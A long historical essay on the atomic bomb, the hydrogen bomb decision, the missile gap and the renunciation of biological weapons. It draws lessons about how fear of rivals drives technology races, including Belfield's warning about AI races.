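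The only source used here for this conversation is Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, recorded many years later. Szilard remembered that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. People worried about AI still retell the exchange, for instance in If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*.

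Rabi's answer states the attention claim well, but Fermi's 10 percent covered only the chance that fission would release neutrons and start a chain reaction, not the chance of dying. A bomb also needed the right material, a means of delivery and a government willing to pay for it. The danger Szilard feared also required that government to be Germany's.

Testing whether Fermi was right also cost little. Szilard's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was before contributing, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend, an inventor, and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn used it to look for the neutrons, and saw them within an afternoon. Fermi also found them in his own experiment. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, part of a US Department of Energy history, these experiments and a French one showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it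 absorbed.

Szilard wanted to keep the result secret, but the French team published in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began a nuclear project straight afterwards, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

### Six thousand dollars

The US Navy heard Fermi explain the physics that spring and did nothing. In July it told Szilard that it had almost no way to support such research. Szilard then went to Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted.

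In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), dated 2 August, Einstein wrote that physicists could almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium soon. Powerful bombs were "conceivable – though much less certain", and they might be too heavy for aircraft. His only hint about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He thought this might be because the son of a senior German official worked at an institute in Berlin that was repeating American experiments.

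Einstein asked only for someone to keep officials informed, secure a supply of uranium ore and help raise private money for experiments. Roosevelt received the letter in October and appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards.

At the Uranium Committee's first meeting, Szilard said that the graphite for the next experiment would cost about $2,000, and that later experiments might bring the total to $6,000. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, replied that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars. The physicist Eugene Wigner said that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be cut. Adamson then told them they could have the $2,000.

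Private industry was no bolder. The research director of the Union Carbon and Carbide Company had told Szilard a few days earlier that he was a gambling man, but couldn't gamble with the stockholders' money. The government's $6,000 didn't arrive until the spring of 1940. Szilard says nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and that spring.

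In June 1940 a group of physicists advising Briggs discussed spending about half a million dollars. Briggs told them he was dissolving the group because Congress might investigate if the government spent that much and the chain reaction failed, and it would look bad that Fermi, Szilard and other recent immigrants had recommended the spending. By Szilard's account, work then stopped for about six months, until Columbia University received a $40,000 contract.

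### The British estimate

Meanwhile, two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had found a reason to think a bomb was practical. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and stops the reaction. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they calculated that about 600 grams of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, would be enough for an explosive chain reaction, and that a bomb of about five kilograms would be as powerful as several thousand tons of dynamite.

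They had no evidence of a German bomb project. They thought one was "quite conceivable" because the theory was public, but they also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had had the idea of separating the two kinds of uranium. They suggested ways to find out, such as watching Germany's uranium purchases and tracing Klaus Clusius, who had invented what they considered the best separation method.

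But Frisch and Peierls did not think Britain should wait for an answer. No shelter would protect a city, so the best reply to a German bomb would be a threat to use a British one. Making the material would take several months at best, so it would be too late to start once Britain knew that Germany had a bomb. They made this case even though they doubted that Britain could use such a weapon, since the radioactivity would kill so many civilians.

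This is an argument from the worst case, and it has the usual weakness of working equally well however unlikely a German bomb was. But Frisch and Peierls also proposed a test. They said the main uncertainty was the critical size, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that would explode, and that separating a little of it would settle the question. They wanted the government to do at least that immediately.

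Their figure for the critical size was much too low. The MAUD Committee, which the British government set up that spring to investigate, reported in July 1941 that a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235. An accurate figure in 1940 would have made the bomb look much harder to build, and officials might have given it less attention.

The MAUD Committee (1941) said it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now expected a bomb to work. It estimated that a plant making enough material for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the first bomb's material could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee could not test the main principle on a small scale, since even the smallest bomb would take a great deal of time and money. But the government could put off the largest spending until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant.

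All the committee knew about Germany was that it had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. The committee added that any capable physicist would probably think of the British approach. It also argued that the effort to build the bomb would not be wasted even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be caught without such a weapon.

### Washington commits itself

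Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, received a draft of the British report in July 1941, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Briggs also had a copy, but he had filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had responded. Oliphant told Ernest Lawrence, a prominent American physicist, about the British results, and Ord credits the two men with getting Washington to act.

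Bush had the National Academy of Sciences review the uranium work again, partly to check the British figures. Its committee, under the physicist Arthur Compton, reported on 6 November 1941, a month before the United States entered the war. The committee wrote that a bomb's success "seems to be as sure as any untried prediction" could be (National Academy of Sciences, 1941), but it put the necessary uranium-235 anywhere between 2 and 100 kilograms. It thought that, with all possible effort, bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years. It estimated that the separation plant would cost between $50 million and $100 million, and everything else about $30 million.

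The committee first asked for only part of that money, some millions of dollars, to build trial separators, obtain samples of uranium-235 for measurement and begin engineering work. It estimated that one to ten tons of uranium-235 could destroy the military and industrial targets in Germany.

By mid-1942 the Americans were moving from research to production, and their fear of Germany was at its height. Compton wrote to Bush in June that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bomb was due. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as American ones. The assumption also helped his case for more money, though Wellerstein thinks his fear was genuine.

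The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. About 60 percent of the money, or roughly $1.1 billion, went to separating uranium, at least ten times what the Academy's committee had expected its plant to cost. The committee's timetable was much more accurate, as the first bombs were ready in the summer of 1945, within the three to four years it had predicted.

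### What Germany was doing

Germany and the United States were in similar positions until 1942. Then, just as the Americans decided to build a bomb, the Germans decided it was no longer a priority. They concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either (Wellerstein, 2015, *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*). They kept working on reactors on a small scale and were still trying to complete one when the war ended.

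Historians differ on how much the German physicists understood. Wellerstein writes that they knew of the same possibilities as the Americans but judged them harder and riskier. Ord cites evidence that they never considered a fast-neutron bomb, the kind that works. Either way, the decision may have been right for Germany, which was short of resources. At its peak, the American project employed about one in every thousand Americans. The Germans were wrong about what the Americans could do, but even with a better forecast, they would have lacked the factories to build a bomb.

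The Allies learned this gradually. Paul Rosbaud, a spy who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany, may have told Britain about the German decision as early as 1942, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls the evidence thin. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and it saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need.

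General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but wrote that as long as definite possibilities pointed the other way, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". His caution was reasonable, since British intelligence might have missed something. But his standard resembled Vice President Cheney's in 2001. He took any remaining chance of a German bomb as a reason to proceed as if there were one, and almost nothing short of occupying Germany could have ruled out that chance.

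In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was using the past tense, telling some of the same people that it had been in a serious race. In November, Allied scientists following the armies into Europe examined German papers and laboratories and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945.

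### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked him because the Soviet Union was an ally losing thousands of soldiers a day. He also began to think that if the Americans needed so long, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

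Rotblat told this story publicly only in 1985, and it may be incomplete. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the project pushed Rotblat out. In Brown's account, Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home and see a communist colleague. It suited the head of the British team to remove everyone who wasn't British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Wellerstein finds the remark about the Soviets plausible, though a little "too perfect". None of this casts doubt on Rotblat's opposition to nuclear weapons, which occupied much of his later life.

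Rotblat also asked why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

Scientists at Los Alamos widely knew that Japan lacked the resources to build an atomic bomb, according to the CERN Courier, so deterrence did not apply to Japan. In June 1943, Bush had told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. The project began as insurance against a German bomb and became a way to attack a country without one, though no single decision marked the change.

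### The chance of setting the air on fire

The project also created a danger of its own. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei collide so violently that some of them fused, and each fusion would release more energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air faster than it escaped, the reaction would spread around the world.

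J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took the problem seriously enough to travel by train to see Compton at a lake house in Michigan. They concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the atmosphere was safe, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). But because Germany might be building its own bomb, they felt they had to carry on while they tried to work out the risk (*The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Nautilus).

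Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was very low. Very hot air gives off X-rays, which pass through the cooler air around it and carry the energy away. In 1946 Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei, a method that later turned out to exaggerate the danger. Even so, they found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion supplied it.

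The first atomic test, in July 1945, therefore went ahead without the measurements that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted. Physicists made those measurements at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s and found that the fusion was even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

The best-known number in this story is unreliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. According to Nautilus, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says instead that he approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. The first figure is a limit on acceptable risk, and it is about nine times the second, which is an estimate of the risk. Bethe rejected both kinds of number. Ignition "is not a matter of probabilities;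 it is simply impossible", he wrote in a rebuttal quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Bethe was right about the physics, but Compton's question still made sense in 1942. Whether the atmosphere could burn was a matter of physical fact, but Compton needed to know how likely it was that the calculations were wrong. The calculations themselves couldn't provide that probability. A group of physicists working quickly, without measurements, would have struggled to justify a claim that their chance of a serious mistake was below three in a million.

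If the limit was real, though, it allowed a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths on average. In a war that was killing millions of people a year, an official who counted only the living might have accepted that risk to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first. Compton told Buck it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which suggests he gave extinction far more weight than a simple count of deaths would.

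But Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. Whatever risk remained, the United States was now taking it to get a weapon for use against Japan, and people all over the world shared that risk without knowing. Compton had chosen his limit with the Nazis in mind, and it should have been stricter once they were defeated.

### Was it a good bet?

A fair judgement of whether the government was right to pay for the bomb has to start from what officials knew when they made each decision. Neither the bomb's success nor the absence of a German bomb settles the question. Ord counts five major powers that tried to develop an atomic bomb during the war, and only the American programme, with British help, finished one.

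By that standard, the United States spent too little at first. Once the experiments of March 1939 had shown that fission released neutrons, a few hundred thousand dollars was a small price for finding out whether a chain reaction would work. In June 1940 Briggs worried that Congress would judge the spending by its outcome, and the fear of looking foolish delayed the work by half a year. That was a poor decision, even though the delay turned out not to matter in the race with Germany, because Germany was about to drop out.

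The commitment of late 1941 was much better justified. Sceptical British physicists had concluded that a bomb would work, and an American committee had checked their conclusion. Germany, where fission was discovered, had excellent physicists, uranium mines and a nuclear project, so it would have been reckless to assume that the project would fail. The Academy also asked for a few million dollars for tests to settle the main uncertainties before anyone spent $100 million. Those tests would have been worth paying for even if they had shown that a bomb was impossible.

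After the middle of 1942 the race with Germany was largely imagined, and its main effect was to make the Americans hurry. To save time, they pursued four ways of separating uranium and a plutonium bomb all at once. This raised the cost of the project and led to mistakes. For example, they gave up on centrifuges when their first designs ran into trouble, but after the war small teams got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and they proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. The Americans also had reason to hurry because a decisive weapon might shorten the war, though historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender.

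The Allies' failure to check on Germany sooner is harder to excuse. In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls had listed signs to look for, and Compton asked for better intelligence in the same memo in which he predicted German bombs by 1943. Groves didn't set up a group to study the enemy's work until late 1943, about a year and a half after Compton's memo. Spies and analysts would have cost very little compared with the factories.

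Better intelligence might not have stopped the project. The MAUD Committee had wanted a bomb even if the war ended first, and Groves, if Rotblat remembered correctly, was already thinking about the Soviet Union. But with better intelligence, officials would have had to say what the bomb was for while they could still choose a slower programme. Instead, fear of Germany justified the rush in 1942, and by the time that fear had gone, the factories were running and the bombs were nearly ready.

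## The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap: acting on fear of a rival

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years. The news still shocked Washington because many officials had forgotten the prediction or had never heard it, according to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). Officials spent the next four months arguing in secret about whether to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In 1957 a Soviet missile test caused similar alarm. Both times, American leaders gave more weight to what the Soviets might do than to estimates of what they were likely to do.

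### Better than even odds

A hydrogen bomb, which officials in 1949 called the "Super", splits heavy nuclei and also fuses light ones, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In the design of the time, an atomic bomb would ignite part of a mass of deuterium, and the burning would spread through the rest. Deuterium is cheap, so builders could make the explosion as large as they liked, as long as something could carry the bomb.

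In early October, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to spend as much talent and money on the Super as the country had spent on the first atomic bombs. The Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, put the question to its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October with J. Robert Oppenheimer as chair.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) wrote that nobody could know whether a design would work without building and testing it. It still gave a determined effort "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". Yet all eight members present opposed such an effort. They wanted more atomic bombs instead, including some for battlefield use.

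Six of the eight argued in a signed majority annex that the United States should never build a Super, because it could devastate so large an area that it might become a weapon of genocide. They thought that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a Super, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective a reply as a Super. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

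Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who had argued in 1939 about whether 10 percent was a remote possibility, signed a minority annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge and could retaliate with atomic bombs.

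The Commission split three to two against the Super. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent President Truman the members' views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). All five accepted that the bomb had a better than even chance of working, that it would take at least three years, and that the Soviets could probably build one in about the same time. They also accepted that by 1956 the Super might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than it could by making more atomic bombs.

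Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, objected that renouncing the Super would give the Soviets a potential monopoly. But he and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction before going ahead. Henry Smyth, who voted with Lilienthal, pointed out that the government could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to proceed at full speed.

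Two weeks later, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss recommended developing the bomb at the highest priority. He too put the odds of success at better than 50-50. The two sides therefore agreed about how likely the bomb was to work, but disagreed about what would happen if the Soviets had it and the United States did not.

### "Can the Russians do it?"

Truman referred the matter to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting, they recommended that he proceed. According to a 1982 account in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." The story comes from an assistant to Acheson, who probably heard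 it from Acheson soon afterwards.

A yes to Truman's question did not by itself justify the decision. The argument "if they can, we must" also depends on the assumptions that the Soviets would build the bomb whatever the Americans did, that the United States would be in danger without a Super even though it had hundreds of atomic bombs, and that it could not catch up if it waited for a Soviet test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had asserted much of this in a paper that Truman had already found persuasive. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop them.

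In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the public only that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". That March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos reported in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (August 1950) that it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible. The main uncertainty was whether a cylinder of deuterium, lit at one end, would burn along its whole length. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had begun checking this on his own initiative, and his calculations indicated that the design would fail.

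In March 1951 Ulam and Edward Teller, the Super's leading advocate, found a different design, in which radiation from an exploding atomic bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel until it is dense enough to burn. The United States tested a device of this kind, called Mike, on 1 November 1952. It exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT, hundreds of times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The General Advisory Committee's odds had therefore been reasonable, although the design it had in mind would not have worked.

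Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, compares two secret assessments from 1952 that disagreed about how much luck had gone into the American design, and so about how likely the Soviets were to find it. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Teller's discovery was largely accidental, so nobody could tell whether the Soviets would make it too. He also thought that anything they had learned from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who left Los Alamos in 1946, would mislead them. Teller replied that the new idea was a slight modification of one that scientists had discussed in 1946, at a conference Fuchs attended, and concluded that the Soviets might be well ahead.

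Soviet records released in the 1990s partly support both men. Fuchs had passed on the idea of compression by radiation in 1948, as Teller feared. But the Soviet physicist who received it, Yakov Zeldovich, did not see its importance. As Bethe had hoped, the Soviets kept working on a version of the failed American design until the end of 1953.

### Would Stalin have held back?

The Soviet programme had started before Truman's decision. According to Gorelik, Zeldovich's group had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1946, and in June 1948 Moscow added a second group, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov wrote in 1989 that Stalin would never have given up the weapon, and that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and exploited it. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside, but as a scientist he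 could only infer what Stalin would have done.

American actions also sped up the Soviet program. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates* (1996), found in Soviet records that a committee met to discuss the bomb within four days of Truman's announcement. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered a bomb with a force of a million tons of TNT, to be ready in 1954. After the Mike test, Beria told his scientists to make every effort. After a larger American test in March 1954, they concluded that an effective design must exist, since the Americans had found it. They worked out compression by radiation within about two months and tested it in November 1955.

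This evidence suggests that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviets but might have delayed them. York estimated how dangerous it would have been for the United States to hold back if the Soviets did not. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets test a superbomb in November 1955, as they did. The Americans start a crash programme after the Soviets' August 1953 test of a smaller bomb that used some fusion, and have their own superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In the case York thought most probable, the Soviets have no American test to encourage them and don't succeed until 1957 or 1958.

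The United States would also have had an enormous lead in ordinary atomic bombs. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 American weapons and 200 Soviet ones. The largest American atomic bomb was more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953. Wellerstein questions part of York's timetable, because Teller and Ulam had their idea while working hard on Truman's programme, and nobody knows how soon they would have had it otherwise. But he doubts that even a Soviet monopoly on superbombs would have been intolerable.

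Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks no president could have survived politically if the Soviets had tested a superbomb first. In his view, Truman was right to choose building the bomb over unilaterally promising not to, the two options his advisers gave him.

Bundy complains that nobody offered Truman a third option, an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs, which Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing. Neither country could be sure its weapon worked without a test, and each could detect the other's tests from outside, as the Americans had done in September 1949. Scientists could have continued their theoretical work, so if one country broke the ban, the other would have been nearly as well prepared.

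Oppenheimer had warned that any arms-control plan less strict than the existing American one would cause so much argument that it would not be ready in time. Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research, privately pressed Acheson in early 1952 to prevent the first test, but by then the programme had too much momentum to stop.

Sakharov's account suggests that Stalin would have refused, and Bundy does not claim otherwise. But asking would have put the Americans at very little disadvantage, since they could have kept working while they waited for an answer. Their failure to ask is therefore harder to defend than their decision to go ahead.

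### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Within weeks the Soviets also launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States did not fly an ICBM over its full range until November 1958.

A panel that President Eisenhower had set up to study civil defence delivered the Gaither report on 7 November 1957. The report warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers at their bases. Without its bombers, the United States could not have retaliated, so the Soviets might have been able to attack or blackmail it. The report recommended building many more missiles and a large number of fallout shelters.

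The intelligence agencies' forecasts rose steeply over the next nine months, but by September 1961 they had collapsed.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place, and 75 to 125 by mid-1963 |

The August 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could produce. People worried about a missile gap read them as a prediction of what it would produce, the same inference Truman's advisers had made in 1950. A study by the CIA (1975) blames the long dispute that followed on a major "information gap". American agencies had too little evidence to agree on a single forecast. In a 1960 estimate, published in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they set out three possible Soviet programmes,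 and the CIA's director and the head of Air Force intelligence backed different ones.

The lack of evidence does not explain everything, however. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, because they started from different assumptions. They did worse on shorter-range missiles, so they were not simply better forecasters.

### What the satellites found

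Gresham writes that before the late 1950s, the CIA's estimates of Soviet missiles were "literal shots in the dark", and the armed services' opinions often counted for more than the CIA's. U-2 spy planes improved the estimates from 1956, but they photographed only parts of the Soviet Union. The first successful Corona satellite returned its film in August 1960.

In early 1961 the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined the Corona photographs themselves. According to Military Wiki, Gilpatric had firmly believed in the missile gap. The Soviet launchers were so large that they should have been easy to see, but the two men found none.

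The revised estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25 (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Analysts had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and the upper figure allowed for launchers they had missed. Air Force intelligence still disagreed, believing that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

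Daniel Ellsberg, who was an analyst at RAND at the time, later wrote that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. The declassified estimate is less precise, but even its upper figure is one-twentieth of the 500 missiles forecast in 1958.

The estimate attributed the shortage to a decision by Soviet leaders, in about 1958, to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and concentrate on developing a better one. The Soviets had meanwhile built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe, so for the time being Soviet missiles mainly threatened America's allies.

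### Who gained from the high figures

The first to benefit from belief in a missile gap was the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American forecasts made the boast believable. Higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers also strengthened the US Air Force's case for more missiles of its own. John F. Kennedy used the gap to attack the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign, although the CIA's director had briefed him that July on the conflicting estimates. Historians still don't know how far Kennedy believed the gap was real.

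None of this proves that anyone invented the figures. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the agency's estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it. It attributes the scare to the impression that Soviet missile and space flights made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency was defending its own record, but Sputnik would have alarmed people even without secret forecasts.

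Correcting the estimate did not end the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. It had other reasons for wanting some of these, since missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack better than bombers on runways. But the September 1961 estimate predicted that Soviet plans would depend partly on how many such silos the Americans built, which is how a security dilemma works. Belief in a Soviet lead that did not exist had helped to produce an American lead, and the Soviets later built a large force of their own.

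### Belfield's warning about AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argues that the United States ran both the atomic race and the missile race by mistake. Germany gave up on an atomic bomb in 1942, and in Belfield's account the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958. In each case, intelligent and well-meaning people thought they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy. Belfield says the main result was that dangerous weapons arrived sooner, perhaps by a decade for the atomic bomb and five years for large numbers of ICBMs.

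Belfield fears that people who worry about AI will repeat the mistake. They might come to believe that a reckless rival, most likely China, has a more than 10 percent chance of developing AGI first. They would then support a crash programme, which would cost about $84 billion a year if it took the same share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. If the rival was not racing, the programme would mainly bring AGI forward, before the safety problems were solved.

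Belfield therefore wants strong evidence of a rival's crash programme before anyone starts one in response. Useful signs might include where large amounts of computing power are going, what governments are spending, and whether leading researchers have stopped publishing. (Whether China is in fact racing is a separate question.)

One reply to Belfield is that these mistakes are obvious only in hindsight. Belfield concedes that the atomic scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. The analysts of December 1957 had an even harder task, because they were trying to predict a choice that Soviet leaders had probably not yet made. The Soviets had also postponed a large ICBM force more than they had rejected one. In 1961 American analysts still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practical.

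Soviet hostility was also real. Stalin had blockaded Berlin and imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe. The hydrogen bomb, which is not among Belfield's examples, is the clearest case against a general rule that feared races are imaginary, because the Soviets had started work on it before Truman decided. Belfield's cases show that a state can badly misjudge a rival, but they can't show how often this happens, because Belfield chose them to illustrate the danger.

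States also underestimate their rivals. Belfield notes that the United States estimated the Soviets would take ten years to build an atomic bomb, but they took four. If the Soviets had deployed hundreds of ICBMs by 1960 and the United States had done nothing, a surprise attack might have destroyed most American bombers. Guarding against such a loss was reasonable even if the missile gap probably did not exist.

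But the United States could guard against it without matching the forecast missile for missile. By 1960 the Air Force kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and the Navy was putting missiles on submarines, which an enemy would struggle to find. Both measures made a surprise attack less attractive whether the Soviets had four missiles or 500. Satellites were an even better investment, because they could show which figure was right. A state that fears a rival's AI programme can likewise pay for intelligence on the programme, and for defences that would be useful in any case, before deciding to race.

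### How secrecy protects a false estimate

A false estimate lasts longer when the people who could correct it never see it, or can't say what they know. In 1949 George Kennan, the head of policy planning at the State Department, was advising on the hydrogen bomb without knowing how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he couldn't judge whether those bombs would be enough to deter the Soviets, one of the main points in dispute. The General Advisory Committee kept its report to itself, as the rules required, while Strauss and other supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied in the Pentagon and Congress. Bundy thinks this left the supporters unopposed. Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea.

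Secrecy was uneven in the missile gap too. Alarming forecasts reached senators and newspaper columnists, but the photographs that cast doubt on those forecasts stayed secret, so Eisenhower could not use them to answer his critics. The Army and Navy doubted the high figures but had little influence. Even the corrected estimate of 1961 was classified above top secret.

Ellsberg describes how classified estimates misled the people who were allowed to read them. In his first summer at RAND, he worked 70-hour weeks. He and his colleagues were obsessed with preventing a surprise attack because the estimates had convinced them that one was possible. "My clearances had been my undoing," he wrote. Access to the estimates made him and his colleagues feel better informed than their critics, who could not examine the figures and point out the errors.

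Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. The CIA said in 1968 that the Soviets were doing all they could to hide information about their missiles, and publishing satellite photographs would have shown them what to conceal. But a government can often publish its conclusions without revealing how it reached them. Gilpatric did so in a speech in October 1961. He said that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, but he did not mention satellites.

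The speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff, but it also humiliated him during a Communist Party congress, a few days after he had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. Belfield thinks the speech may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, when the Soviets put medium-range missiles, which they had in large numbers, within range of the United States.

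## Four later cases: biological weapons, missile defence, Japanese computing and quantum code-breaking

The United States built the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and a large missile force partly because it feared that a rival would get them first. It has responded differently to other frightening technologies. In 1969 it gave up biological weapons, which it already knew how to make. In the 1980s it spent tens of billions of dollars on a missile shield that many physicists doubted would work. It also spent about $1 billion on AI and advanced computing, partly because of a Japanese computing project. It is now replacing much of its encryption to guard against code-breaking quantum computers, which nobody has built. For each case, this section describes what people feared, how likely they thought it was, what the government did, what that cost and what happened.

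### Biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had been developing biological weapons for more than 25 years. It had stockpiled anthrax and other agents and run large trials in the Pacific, so officials had little doubt that the weapons could kill on a large scale. They were less sure what use the weapons had. Germs take days to make people ill, and the wind can blow them back over the attacker. Biological weapons are also far cheaper than nuclear weapons, so American research might have shown poorer countries how to kill as many people as nuclear weapons could.

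That spring the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, called for an immediate review, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The review took more than six months. On 25 November President Nixon renounced biological weapons, whose consequences he called "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, the National Security Council told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and treat the two separately. This made it easier to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones. Defensive research continued, and the Army destroyed its biological weapons over the next few years.

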